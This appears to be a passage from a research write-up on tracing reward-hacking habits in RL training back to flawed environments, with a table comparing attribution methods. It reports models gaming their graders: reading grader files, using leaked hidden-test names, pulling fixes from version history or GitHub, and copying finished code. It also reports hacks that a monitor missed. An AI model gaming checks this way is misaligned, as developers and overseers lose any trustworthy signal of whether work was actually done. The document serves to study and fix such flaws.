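Recent audits suggest that shared flaws are common. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training run in which developers searched the model's attempts for suspicious patterns, such as commands that read the grader's files or a project's later history. They sorted the problems by mechanism instead of by environment. Of 147 environments, 60 gave the model some form of the reference answer, most often through feedback text, attached data or error messages. One environment returned the names of the hidden tests after every failed submission.

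*Maco-RL* (2026) reports related flaws in two families of training environments and two benchmarks. In some tasks, the model retrieved the fix from the project's version history, and in others it copied a finished implementation from a build folder or a parallel source folder. Grouping these environments by the location of the leak would produce several small groups, but they all reward the habit of looking for an existing solution, so they could also form a single group. If that habit carries over between environments, the larger group is the right one to test, because each small group could mask the effect of removing another.

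Repairing an environment may also fail to stop it from rewarding the habit. After the *Avalon-M1* developers deleted the later project history from one environment, the model fetched the code or the fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 audited attempts. Those attempts earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. A leave-group-out test at that stage would have compared two versions of the environment that both rewarded copying. Deleting the environment would have given a clearer answer.

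The same problem arises in other collections of tasks. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit in which three strong models tried to cheat on 1,860 tasks. They succeeded on 409 (22%) and often found several exploits for the same task. The researchers conclude that a developer has to search for new weaknesses after each repair. For attribution, this means checking that the model can no longer earn the suspected reward before drawing conclusions from an unchanged habit.

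*Avalon-M1*'s developers merged 305 fixes during a single run. The fixes improved the environments, but there was no comparison run from which to calculate a leave-group-out score.

Incomplete groups are less of a problem for methods that alter the trained model instead of retraining it. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) tests a method that confines what a model learns from flagged attempts to a part of the model that the developer can later remove. In six toy environments with a 135-million-parameter model, the monitor could recognize only some of the hacks, but the method still reduced hacking to zero in most cases, including the hacks that the monitor missed. However, when the researchers swapped the detectable and undetectable hacks in an arithmetic environment, the trained model continued to hack about 60% of the time. The method still worked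 after the swap in two other environments, which the paper attributes to the monitor still detecting a substantial share of the hacks. A developer who has identified only a small part of a group therefore can't rely on this approach either.

The table compares the methods on the 40-environment case. The run counts assume that the full-data result is already known, and stronger seed noise would increase them.

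| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Training runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random subsets at one inclusion rate | Each flawed environment, if the rate suits the threshold | All of them, if the rate is too high | About 200 at p = 2/7 |
| Average marginal effect over four rates | Each flawed environment, without a known threshold | Causes split into many copies, and whether a cause is redundant | About 550 |
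| Interaction-aware influence functions | Overlap between items that still have some effect | Any set on a flat plateau | None |
| Minimal flipping sets | A small set that reverses one prediction | Sets whose members all score near zero | None to search, one to check |
| Greedy removal with refitting | Partly masked items | Exact ties, and sets that exclude the item with the largest individual effect | 225 for six removals, nearly 700 before any score rises |
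| Direct search for the threshold | Every flawed environment, if the threshold is sharp | Diluted causes and weak environments | 45, or 90 with repeats |
| Removing or repairing a suspected group | The group's joint effect | Groups with fewer than six of the eight flawed environments | 1 per guess |
| Training on a suspected group alone | Whether the group can produce the habit | Groups with fewer than three flawed environments, and other sources of the habit | 1 per guess |
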